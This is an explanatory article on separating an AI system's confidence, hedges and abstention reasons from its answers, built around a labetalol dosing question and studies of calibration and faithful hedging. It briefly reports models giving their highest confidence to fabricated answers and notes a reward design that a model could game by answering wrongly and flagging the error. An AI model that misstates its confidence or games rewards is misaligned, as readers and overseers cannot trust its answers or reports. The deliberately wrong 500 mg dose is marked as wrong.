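# How AI systems should report uncertainty and abstention separately from their answers

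## Why an answer and a report about it might be kept apart

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers can be wrong and still read smoothly, so the people who build and use these systems want some sign of how far to rely on a given answer. The chatbot can put this sign in the answer's wording, by writing "probably" or "I am not sure". The system can also show it separately, as a number beside the answer, a label under it or, when there is no answer, a code for the reason. Separating the sign from the wording has both benefits and drawbacks, and a question about a common drug illustrates most of them.

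### One question and four replies

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) used a question about the dosage of labetalol, a beta-blocker, in a study of how people judge chatbot answers. For most adults with high blood pressure, the starting dose is 100 mg twice a day. This figure appears in *Trandate 100 mg film-coated tablets* (emc, 2022), the British prescribing information for one brand, and in *Labetalol Hydrochloride Tablets, USP* (American Health Packaging, 2024), the US label for a generic version.

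The wrong reply that Warren and colleagues wrote for their study could hurt a patient who followed it. It sets the starting dose at 500 mg twice a day, five times too much, and allows up to 7,400 mg a day, while both prescribing documents set the maximum at 2,400 mg. Yet it has the same layout and calm tone as the right reply, and both end with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional.

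A chatbot that has the correct figure could respond in at least these four ways:

| Form of the reply | What the system returns |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Labetalol for high blood pressure starts at 100 mg twice a day." |
| Answer with hedges | "Labetalol for high blood pressure probably starts at 100 mg twice a day, though I am not sure about older patients." |
| Answer with a confidence field | "Labetalol for high blood pressure starts at 100 mg twice a day." In a separate field: `confidence: 0.85` |
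| No answer, with a reason code | `answer: null` and `reason: patient_details_missing` |

The plain answer contains nothing false for an ordinary adult, but it omits a good deal. In the British document, elderly patients start at 50 mg twice a day, and a history of wheezing or asthma rules the drug out. The American label lets elderly patients start at 100 mg like everyone else, though it also includes an instruction in capital letters that dosage must be individualized. A reader of the plain answer learns neither that the two documents agree about most adults nor that they differ about elderly patients.

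The hedged answer does better there. An in-text hedge is a word or phrase inside the answer that signals doubt, and this reply has two. "I am not sure about older patients" refers to a real disagreement between sources, and a woman asking on behalf of her eighty-year-old father would know what to check. "Probably" is much less useful because it could apply to the amount, the frequency or both, and readers will differ over how likely "probably" is. The stock advice to consult a professional is an even weaker signal, since in the study's material it appears with both the right dose and the wrong dose.

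### A number or label outside the answer

The reply with a confidence field has exactly the same wording as the plain answer. The doubt is now in a separate report, meaning a statement about an answer that reaches the reader outside the answer's own text. A report can say how confident the system is in its answer, what the answer is based on, or why the system didn't give one. It can still be visible alongside the answer. Warren and colleagues put theirs directly under the chatbot's reply, as a label or as a percentage (85% for high confidence, 30% for low).

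The 0.85 is a stated confidence, the probability that the model reports of its answer being correct. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the example that an answer reported at 80% confidence should be right four times in five, so about 85 of every hundred answers marked 0.85 should be right. The number does not mean that 85% of the sentence is true, or that the dose suits 85% of patients. It also doesn't show that the problem is with older patients in particular. To convey that, the designer would have to add another field or leave the hedge in.

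Stated confidence comes in several formats. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let the model answer, then used a separate request to get a whole number from 0 to 100 on a line beginning "Confidence:", and divided that number by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had the model pick one of ten phrases, each tied to a range of probability, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). On that scale the labetalol answer would be "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9). Such a phrase looks just like a hedge, but it counts as a separate report because it has a fixed place outside the answer and a list gives its intended meaning.

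Both formats differ from a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. A trace can also contain doubts, such as whether an elderly patient should start at 50 mg, but it is rough working addressed to no one, and the model may abandon a doubt a few lines later. A separate report is addressed to a reader, such as a patient or a piece of software, and that reader can hold the system to it. The researchers who asked for the "Confidence:" line and those who supplied the ten phrases both kept the report separate from the reasoning by instructing the model to give its rating with no reasoning or explanation.

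### A blank answer and its reason

The last reply in the table is an abstention, meaning that the system gives no answer, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as put. The second reason applies here, since a careful system might be unable to name a starting dose without the patient's age and any history of asthma. The label `patient_details_missing` is a reason code, a fixed value that a program can read to identify why there is no answer.

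A refusal would leave the same blank, but because a rule or value forbids the answer, whether or not the model knows it. A company might, for instance, bar its chatbot from giving any dosing advice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the models in ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. That choice did not depend on what the model knew about the subject. If the code given for the blank is true, the person asking can use it to decide what to do next. Someone who sees `patient_details_missing` can supply the age and ask again, while someone who sees a code for a forbidden topic should ring a pharmacist, since no extra detail will help.

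Commercial interfaces already separate refusals from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes a model's output fit fields the developer chooses, puts a safety refusal in its own field, named "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes an equivalent value, "stop_reason", which a program can check for "refusal". They don't do the same for abstention. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that a refusal in OpenAI's feature meant unsafe content, and asked for a way to have the model decline for other reasons, such as an image with nothing to see in it.

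Developers can build part of this themselves. Under OpenAI's scheme, a field can hold a number within set limits or one value from a fixed list, so both `0.85` and `patient_details_missing` would fit. Developers do have to allow for empty fields, because the model returns something for every field, and OpenAI warns that it may hallucinate, or make things up, when the input is unrelated to the fields. If a question has no single dose for an answer, the model is likely to put a number in the dose field anyway, unless the field also accepts `null`, which lets the model leave it empty.

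### Arguments for separation

A reply can include both a hedge in its wording and a separate confidence field, so designers don't have to choose between them. The arguments are about whether the separate field is worth including and how much of the uncertainty it should express.

People, programs and auditors need different things from the same answer. The woman asking for her father needs to know what to check, and a sentence works well for that. Software that copies doses into a form needs a value to compare with a threshold, so that it can send anything below, say, 0.9 to a pharmacist. An auditor needs the same item in the same place for thousands of answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that people and systems increasingly use answers before anyone can verify every claim, and that one model's text often becomes the input to another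 process.

Separation also lets a tester grade the answer and the confidence report separately. Suppose a model answers 500 mg and reports a confidence of 0.1. The answer is useless but the report is accurate, and the tester can record both facts, or train the model on one without disturbing the other. When both are in one paragraph, a grader who likes confident prose may reward the model for dropping "probably", much as a test that gives zero for both blank and wrong answers rewards guessing.

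A separate confidence score can also be checked against outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 800 of every thousand answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct, and nobody has to decide beforehand what "probably" meant. Models can fail this check. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models reported their highest confidence on fabricated answers. Putting the score in a fixed place makes such failures easy to count.

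### Arguments against it

The simplest objection to separating an answer from its confidence report is that the report gets lost. Someone copies "100 mg twice a day" into a message to a relative without the 0.85 confidence that came with it, or a program saves only the answer field. A hedge written into the sentence is copied with it, unless somebody edits it out. The loss matters most when the reported confidence is low, because someone who sees only the copied text can't tell that a wrong dose came with a confidence of 0.3.

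A number may also look more precise than it is. Two decimal places look like a measurement, but the model may simply have produced a number when asked for one. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels and found them more "exact", but others found them vague because nothing showed how the system had arrived at them. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the verification. Coarser labels would reduce the false precision but would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

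Finally, the report may contradict the text. A reply could call 500 mg "the widely accepted dose" while its confidence field holds 0.3, or hedge every clause while the field holds 0.95. When the number comes from a separate request made after the answer, nothing guarantees that it will match the text. A person who reads only the text and a program that reads only the field would then act differently on the same reply, and neither could detect the contradiction.

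## What a separate report can contain and how it is produced

The confidence field in the labetalol reply held a single figure, 0.85. For that figure to be meaningful, a designer has to decide what it measures, how the system produces it, whether the model gives it before or after working out the answer, and how much of the reply it covers. Two chatbots that both show "85%" may differ on all four.

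### Probability, evidence and gaps

Most confidence fields hold the probability that the answer is correct, but a report can also describe the quality of the evidence behind the answer. Suppose a chatbot reports 0.5 on two questions. One is whether elderly patients start labetalol at 50 mg twice a day, on which there is plenty of evidence, but the British and American documents disagree. The other is about an obscure drug that hardly appears in the model's training text, so the model has no reason to lean either way. The probability is the same, but someone should ask which country's guidance applies in the first case and find a document about the drug in the second.

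Government analysts faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence can rest on the quantity and quality of their sources and on their understanding of the topic. They must express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also note causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or the age of the information. The standards are still in force, and ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates their latest approval to June 2023.

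The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, makes a sharper distinction. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Likelihood is a probability, and "likely" means 66 to 100 percent. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with the degree of agreement. The note tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. It also tells them not to use "about as likely as not", the term for 33 to 66 percent, to express a lack of knowledge, as the chatbot did with its 0.5 for the obscure drug.

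Both systems use "confidence" to mean how well a judgment is supported, whereas AI researchers use it to mean the probability of being right. A "High confidence" label under the labetalol reply could therefore mean either. "Likely" is also ambiguous because the two institutions give it different probability ranges, so a chatbot that uses the word needs to publish its own range.

Professionals still confuse probability with confidence even when they report them on separate scales. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, then discontinued the trial. National Intelligence University (2024), a paper written in 2019, describes the trial and concludes that the directive's rule about separate sentences did not end the confusion, and that most analysts seemed to default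 to "moderate" confidence. One reason for the confusion is that the same facts bear on both measures. As an example of a nonsensical pair, the paper gives a hypothetical judgment that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen tomorrow, made with low confidence. *Confident, likely, or both* records similar criticism of the IPCC scales, that authors applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear.

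A chatbot designer can use software to catch the nonsensical pairs, for instance by flagging any answer with a probability of 0.99 and "limited" evidence. The designer could also follow the IPCC, which usually gives one measure or the other. In IPCC reports, a probability on its own implies that confidence is high or very high. Under that rule, the labetalol reply could show 0.85 if the system had found the prescribing documents, but only a description of the evidence if the model was answering from memory.

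A report can also list information missing from the question. The starting dose of labetalol depends on the care setting as well as age and asthma, since Pfizer recommends starting at 200 mg when patients begin the tablets in hospital. The 100 mg claim could have a probability of 0.95 for adults in general and still be wrong for the person asking. Unlike a probability, a field that lists `age`, `asthma_history` and `care_setting` shows that person what to supply.

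### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability is to have the model write one. The developer instructs the model to follow its answer with a number between 0 and 1, which the model generates like any other text. This takes a few extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The number reflects what the model has learned to write after similar questions and answers, and it need not match any internal measure of confidence. Without suitable training, a model may therefore write 0.9 after almost every answer.

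Another option is a second pass, in which the developer sends the question and the model's answer back to the model and asks how likely that answer, such as "100 mg twice a day", is to be correct. This takes another request, in which the model rereads everything but writes very little. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used this method on multiple-choice questions and compared the ratings with a measure taken from the model's token probabilities. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the second-pass ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o and the other models in that experiment are now old, so the result is better evidence that the methods measure different things than of how well either would work today.

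As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and if the provider makes these probabilities available, reading them takes almost no extra work. In the multiple-choice experiment the answer was a single digit, so the researchers could read off the probability of the chosen option. They then corrected it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant on 1,000 separate questions so that the corrected probabilities would match how often the model was right. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which would turn a raw 98% into about 72% if there were only two options.

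An ordinary sentence has no single digit to read. Multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the claim is true. The two differ partly because a claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose the right dose is 100 mg, and the model could express it in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.09, and could express a 500 mg dose in one way, with a probability of 0.10. The most probable single sentence is then wrong, even though the model would give the right dose nine times in ten. Longer sentences also tend to score lower because they have more probabilities to multiply.

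Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of a claim would solve that problem, but the total would be the probability that the model makes the claim, not that the claim is true. A model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it often. Temperature scaling addresses this by adjusting the probabilities to better match how often the answers are correct, but the adjustment is reliable only for questions like the ones used to fit it.

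Agreement among repeated samples is a rough way of doing that addition. The system asks the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. If eight of them give 100 mg, the report is 0.8. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, plus the work of grouping, and more still when the model reasons at length each time. The method detects guessing because guesses vary from sample to sample, but if the model has firmly learned a wrong dose, all ten samples give that dose and the report is 1.0.

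A trained probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its output. Researchers record the activations (the numbers passing through the network) for many questions, then fit a small formula that predicts a chosen quantity from them. They need access to the model's internals and examples for which that quantity is known, but the fitted probe takes very little computation to use. *Causal Evidence* took activations from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, just before it answered. A probe explained 58% of the variation in the corrected token probabilities and 39% of the variation in the second-pass ratings. The activations did only modestly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they held much less information about whether the model was right than about how confident it would appear.

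### Before or after the reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can report its confidence before reasoning or after answering. Suppose it answers the labetalol question correctly on 24 of 32 attempts. Before reasoning, the best figure it can give is 0.75 on every attempt. After answering, a good figure would be close to 1 on the attempts that ended in 100 mg and close to 0 on those that ended in 500 mg. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning, *y* the answer and *c* = 1 means "correct", the first figure estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*) and the second estimates P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *y*).

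Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to give both. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. For each question the model made 32 attempts, each containing an early figure, reasoning, an answer and a late figure. The reward for one attempt was

reward = *c* + *f* + [1 − (*p*_early − *s*)²] + [1 − (*p*_late − *c*)²]

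Here *f* is 1 if the attempt followed the required format, and *s* is the share of the 32 attempts that were correct. The early figure scores highest when it matches the model's success rate on the question, and the late figure scores highest when it matches the result of that one attempt. A wrong answer of 500 mg gets 0.19 from the last term if its late figure is 0.9, but 0.99 if its late figure is 0.1. Without the first term, a model could score well by giving wrong answers and reporting that they are probably wrong.

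The team trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on about 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods in which the model gives only one figure. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into bins by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. They also measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

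On 1,000 other maths problems, the smaller model's calibration error was 0.028 with CALIBER and 0.059 with the best single-figure method. With CALIBER, its accuracy was 78.0%, against 78.9% for a version trained only to be correct. The larger model's calibration error was 0.022 with CALIBER and 0.023 with another method. But the other method's AUROC was only 0.508, which means that it gave nearly the same figure to everything and was right only on average. CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797, slightly below that of two other methods. All these results may look slightly better than they should, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

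The advantage partly carried over to other subjects. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the larger model's calibration error was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.090 with the best competing method. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that every version got about 95% wrong, a competing method had a lower error than CALIBER, 0.374 compared with 0.399.

All these scores are for the late figure. The early figures, which Finlay and colleagues list in an appendix, are worse. On SimpleQA, the larger model's early figure averaged 0.88 both for questions it later got right and for those it got wrong, though it answered only about one in twenty correctly. Anyone using that figure to choose which questions to send to a human expert would have sent almost none. After reasoning, the averages dropped to 0.53 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones, which is better but still far too high. The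 smaller model's early figure was more useful on maths, averaging 0.79 for questions it got right and 0.63 for the others.

One of the maths examples shows how reasoning can reveal a problem that the question alone would not. One person catches flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each one infected per round. The smaller model began with a confidence of 0.8. It set up the wrong equation and got a solution of about 13.5, although the answer had to be a whole number. It then settled on 14 (the correct answer is 13) and lowered its confidence to 0.3.

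To check whether each figure needs its own training target, the team also ran a version with the targets swapped. For both models, this version had a higher calibration error than CALIBER on all three non-maths sets. On maths, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap. The swapped run appears to have kept the smaller model's schedule of 400 steps of preliminary training and 100 of full training, whereas CALIBER's larger model had 100 and 400. That difference may account for some of the larger model's gap.

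The labetalol reply should show the late figure beside the answer, because an early figure would be the same whichever dose the model wrote. If an early figure were reliable, it could still save money on computation, because a question could go to a pharmacist before the model starts reasoning.

### How much of the reply one number covers

Suppose the chatbot replies, "Labetalol for high blood pressure starts at 100 mg twice a day, and elderly patients start at 50 mg twice a day." The first claim is correct for most adults, but whether the second is correct depends on which document you follow. Say the right probabilities are 0.95 for the first claim and 0.55 for the second.

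A single number for the whole reply has to combine the two claims' probabilities. If it is the probability that everything in the reply is correct, it must lie between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on how often the two claims are wrong together. A reader who sees 0.52 may reject a good dose for an ordinary adult. If the number is an average, it is 0.75, which is too low for the first claim and too high for the second. Neither number shows the reader which claim is doubtful. Two independent claims with probabilities of about 0.72 each would also give 0.52, and a reader of that reply would need to check both.

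Longer replies make this worse, because a reply with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only about a 60% chance of being entirely correct. Readers may also not take a percentage to mean the chance that the whole reply is correct. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought it meant the proportion of the response that was accurate. One of them suggested marking the less certain parts and asking the reader to fact-check those.

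Rating each claim separately would do that. The system splits the reply into statements that make sense on their own, adding the drug's name to "elderly patients start at 50 mg twice a day", for example, and then obtains a figure for each. This takes extra computation, and a careless split can change the meaning. In the IPCC guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to evaluate and report the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another. A chatbot could report high confidence in the dose that the British document gives for elderly patients while having no information about whether the person asking is elderly.

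Reporting uncertainty for single words takes little extra computation, since token probabilities already exist, but most words don't express a claim. A low probability on "starts" may only mean that the model nearly wrote "begins". In the labetalol reply, the useful probabilities are those for "100" and "50", and shading every word by its probability would make them hard to pick out from harmless choices of phrasing.

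### An example record

A developer who rates each claim after the answer, in a second pass, could return the following record. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

```json
{
  "answer": "Labetalol for high blood pressure starts at 100 mg twice a day, and elderly patients start at 50 mg twice a day.",
  "claims": [
    {
      "text": "Most adults start labetalol at 100 mg twice a day.",
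      "p_correct": 0.95,
      "evidence": "robust",
      "agreement": "high",
      "missing": ["asthma_history", "care_setting"]
    },
    {
      "text": "Elderly patients start labetalol at 50 mg twice a day.",
      "p_correct": 0.55,
      "evidence": "medium",
      "agreement": "low",
      "missing": ["country"]
    }
  ],
  "method": "second_pass",
  "timing": "after_answer",
  "reason_code": null
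}
```

The field name `p_correct` avoids the word "confidence", which has two meanings, while `evidence` and `agreement` are the IPCC's terms. Software with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the first claim and send the second to a pharmacist, along with the note that the country matters. The report includes `method` and `timing` because 0.55 from a second pass and 0.55 from repeated samples are different measurements, and a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. `reason_code` is filled only when the system abstains, so it is empty here.

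## Whether the wording of an answer agrees with the model's confidence

The example record gives the two labetalol claims probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, but the answer text states both without hedging. Someone who reads only the text cannot tell that the second claim has little better than even odds of being right. Researchers have a term for wording that matches the model's confidence, and a way to measure the match.

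### Faithful wording and calibration

Faithful expression is wording that sounds as certain as the model's measured confidence warrants, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure that most later work uses. They estimate the model's confidence from agreement among repeated samples.

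Suppose a model, asked for the starting dose of labetalol, replies, "The starting dose is 500 mg twice a day." A tester asks 20 more times, and the model answers 500 mg every time. The answer is wrong, but its wording is faithful because it accurately reflects how confident the model is. A calibration test would count the answer against the model, since it compares confidence with the facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

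A second model originally replied, "The starting dose is 100 mg twice a day," which is correct. It answers 100 mg in only nine of the 20 repeats and gives various other doses in the rest. The wording is unfaithful because it sounds sure when the model is unsure, and a patient who asked again would more likely than not get a different dose. Because the answer is correct, the problem would not show up in an accuracy test, or in a calibration test that treated the wording as a measure of the model's confidence.

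A tester can therefore check whether a single answer is faithful without knowing the correct dose, but needs many answers and an answer key to check calibration. A patient still can't infer from faithful wording that a dose is safe.

### Measuring it, step by step

The tester has a language model split the reply into claims, such as the example record's claim about most adults and its claim about elderly patients. The tester then collects, say, 20 more replies and has a language model check whether each one contradicts any of the claims. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of replies that don't contradict it. Suppose this share is 19 of 20 for the first claim (0.95) and 11 of 20 for the second (0.55).

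Next, a language model acting as a judge rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The rating stands for the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Neither claim has a hedge, so suppose both get 1.0. The score for the reply is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The gaps are 0.05 and 0.45, so the score is 0.75. Adding "possibly" to the second claim might lower its decisiveness to 0.5 and raise the score to 0.95. Adding "possibly" to both claims would bring the score back to 0.75, because the first claim would sound much too doubtful.

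Longer replies complicate the second step, since some of the 20 repeats may not mention elderly patients. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted each such repeat as half a contradiction. They also compared the ratings of their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with people's ratings of how decisive a text sounds, and found correlations of about 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. With the scoring instructions from the 2024 paper, the correlation for short answers was only 0.21, so scores from different papers may differ partly because of the judge.

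### The averaged score

A plain average of faithfulness over many replies would give confident models high scores even if they never hedged. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this. The tester sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, averages faithfulness within each bin, and averages the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.95 in the top bin, 0.05 in the bottom bin, and 0.5 overall.

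Researchers therefore treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to confidence. A model that never hedges does score about 0.5, but a model that sounded half sure of everything would score 0.75, because its wording would be 0.25 away from its confidence on average. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges match its confidence. It is better to check whether the model is more confident in the answers that sound more certain. Yona and colleagues plotted this in 2024 for two of their best-scoring combinations of model and prompt and found a weak correlation.

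The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current state-of-the-art models, but doesn't name the models beside the figure. The range fits the results of two earlier studies of models that are now old. The 2024 paper covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of the first Gemini, with scores from 0.51 to 0.70. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Tulu families. With the best of several prompts for each data set, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. When not asked to express uncertainty, they averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, so the range in the 2026 paper fairly describes only models that have been asked to hedge.

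*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores of 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.70 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, all specially prompted to reflect on their confidence. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. These scores are not directly comparable with the older ones because they use a revised measure, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. The revision avoids nearly empty bins but also changes the baseline. A model whose confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1 would score about 0.8 without ever hedging.

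A model's measured confidence also depends on the method used to measure it. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same reasoning traces. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a set of very hard expert questions, average confidence was 0.82 when measured from the model's internal activity, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. The wording of the traces had an average decisiveness of 0.55, which is far too doubtful compared with the first figure but about right compared with the second. The model answered only 11% of the questions correctly. Gani and colleagues also compared matched models with and without reasoning training and found that the training did not by itself make the wording more faithful to the model's confidence.

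### The case for keeping doubt in the text

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that models may never cleanly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If so, a model that must either answer flatly or give no answer will mislead people or withhold much of what it knows. Hedging lets the model give its best answer and mark it as a guess. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a properly hedged answer of "500 mg" would be a hypothesis for the reader to check. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from one that still needs testing.

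They also consider this goal more achievable than eliminating errors, because faithful hedging depends only on the model itself. A model that answers "500 mg" has to estimate whether it would give that answer again, not whether the answer is correct. Words can also explain the doubt, which a single score can't. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" can ask a clearer question, and one who reads "I do not recall" can check a reference book. In response to the objection that users prefer decisive answers, they say that a model can hedge one date or one line of code and state the rest without hedging.

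The argument is persuasive about what a number alone omits, but a separate report can also include a reason, as the `missing` field did. The argument is less persuasive about harm because, whatever the error is called, a patient who reads "perhaps 500 mg" and takes 500 mg has still taken an overdose.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give more practical reasons for using hedges. Hedges require neither repeated sampling nor token probabilities, which commercial providers often hide, and users don't normally ask for a confidence score. But most models had to be told to hedge, and even then the results varied. On obscure factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges separated right from wrong answers much better than the confidence scores it gave on request (AUROC 0.82 against 0.49). GPT-5's confidence scores did better than its hedges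 (0.72 against 0.53).

### Hedges woven in or placed after

If a model should express doubt in its text, it could do so within the sentence that gives the answer or after it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models both ways. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that are hard for models, and measured how well each answer agreed with the other nine. They then used that agreement to choose a hedge from a fixed list, which ran from "impossible" for agreement up to 0.1 to "certain" for agreement above 0.9.

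In one version, another language model wove the hedge into the sentence, as in "It is very likely that labetalol starts at 100 mg." In the other, a stock phrase followed the untouched answer, as in "Labetalol starts at 100 mg. It is very likely." The team trained each model on its own answers with the hedges added, so that it would learn to hedge without changing what it answered. The cMFG scores on PopQA were:

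| Version | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no request to hedge | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge placed after | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Woven-in hedges did better for all three models. The difference was smaller when the team tested OLMo2 13B on two other question sets (0.76 against 0.74, and 0.77 against 0.74). Training lowered that model's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven-in hedges may be easier to learn because they read more naturally.

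The team also trained OLMo2 13B to produce a number instead of a phrase. This version scored 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on each of the other two sets, slightly above the version with hedges in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that expressing uncertainty in the text works better than reporting it in a separate field. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, since nobody has to judge how decisive a number sounds.

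A model can also score well while giving very odd replies. More than half of the woven-in answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. The scoring counts this as a low-confidence answer, but most people would read it as a denial and wonder why the model mentioned him.

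### One hedge, many readers

Readers assign different probabilities to the same words, which is the main difficulty with in-text hedges. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own work, and they consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

An average hides such differences between readers. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.5 and it writes "I believe". If half its readers take that to mean 0.3 and half 0.7, a judge that matches the average reader rates it at 0.5, and the sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.0. Yet every reader misjudges the model's confidence by 0.2, and those who read it as 0.3 may check the dose while the others take it without checking.

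The data from Tao and colleagues probably understate how differently people interpret hedged wording. They collected 50,000 ratings from online workers, five for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept a rating only if it was within one standard deviation of their most reliable raters' average for sentences at that confidence level. That left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings they required. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as 100 for a sentence that declined to answer. But the filter would also discard ratings from attentive people who read "I believe" differently. They then trained a small program to predict the average ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points out of 100 on sentences where the remaining raters largely agreed.

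A published list of meanings, like those of ODNI and the IPCC, would help only readers who see and remember it. Eikema and colleagues use yet another range for "likely", 55 to 70%. They also tried a second list, with phrases such as "good chance" and "reasonably possible", and got a similar score of 0.80. But they gave the judge the new meanings too, so the result shows that a model can learn either list, not that a reader without the list would understand the phrases.

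Alternatively, regular users might learn what a particular model means by "probably", but only if the model uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated the model's average confidence behind each hedge on one set, then checked how far that average was from its confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set but 0.26 on other sets. A user who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" from history questions could be badly misled by the word on medical ones.

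The order of the hedges was more stable than their values, though mostly because unhedged sentences kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between question sets for Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user of that model could learn that a hedged sentence is less certain than an unhedged one, but little about the difference between "probably" and "I think".

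### When the text and the field disagree

Suppose a reply reads "The dose is 500 mg" while its confidence field holds 0.3. If 0.3 accurately measures the model's confidence, the gap between the certainty of the wording and that confidence is 0.7, and the faithfulness score is only 0.3.

The designer should first find out why the text and the confidence field disagree by asking the question another 20 times. If about six of the replies give 500 mg, the text overstates the model's confidence. If all 20 do, the text matches the model's confidence and the low number comes from something else, perhaps a correction based on the model's past errors. Since 500 mg is wrong, that correction is right to lower the number, and raising it to match the text would remove the only warning.

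Correcting a model's confidence number can make its wording match its confidence less well. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested one method that has a model set out facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. On PopQA, this method cut GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG, which measures how well wording matches confidence, from 0.57 to 0.21. Temperature scaling had mixed effects. A designer who makes the number more accurate therefore has to check the wording again.

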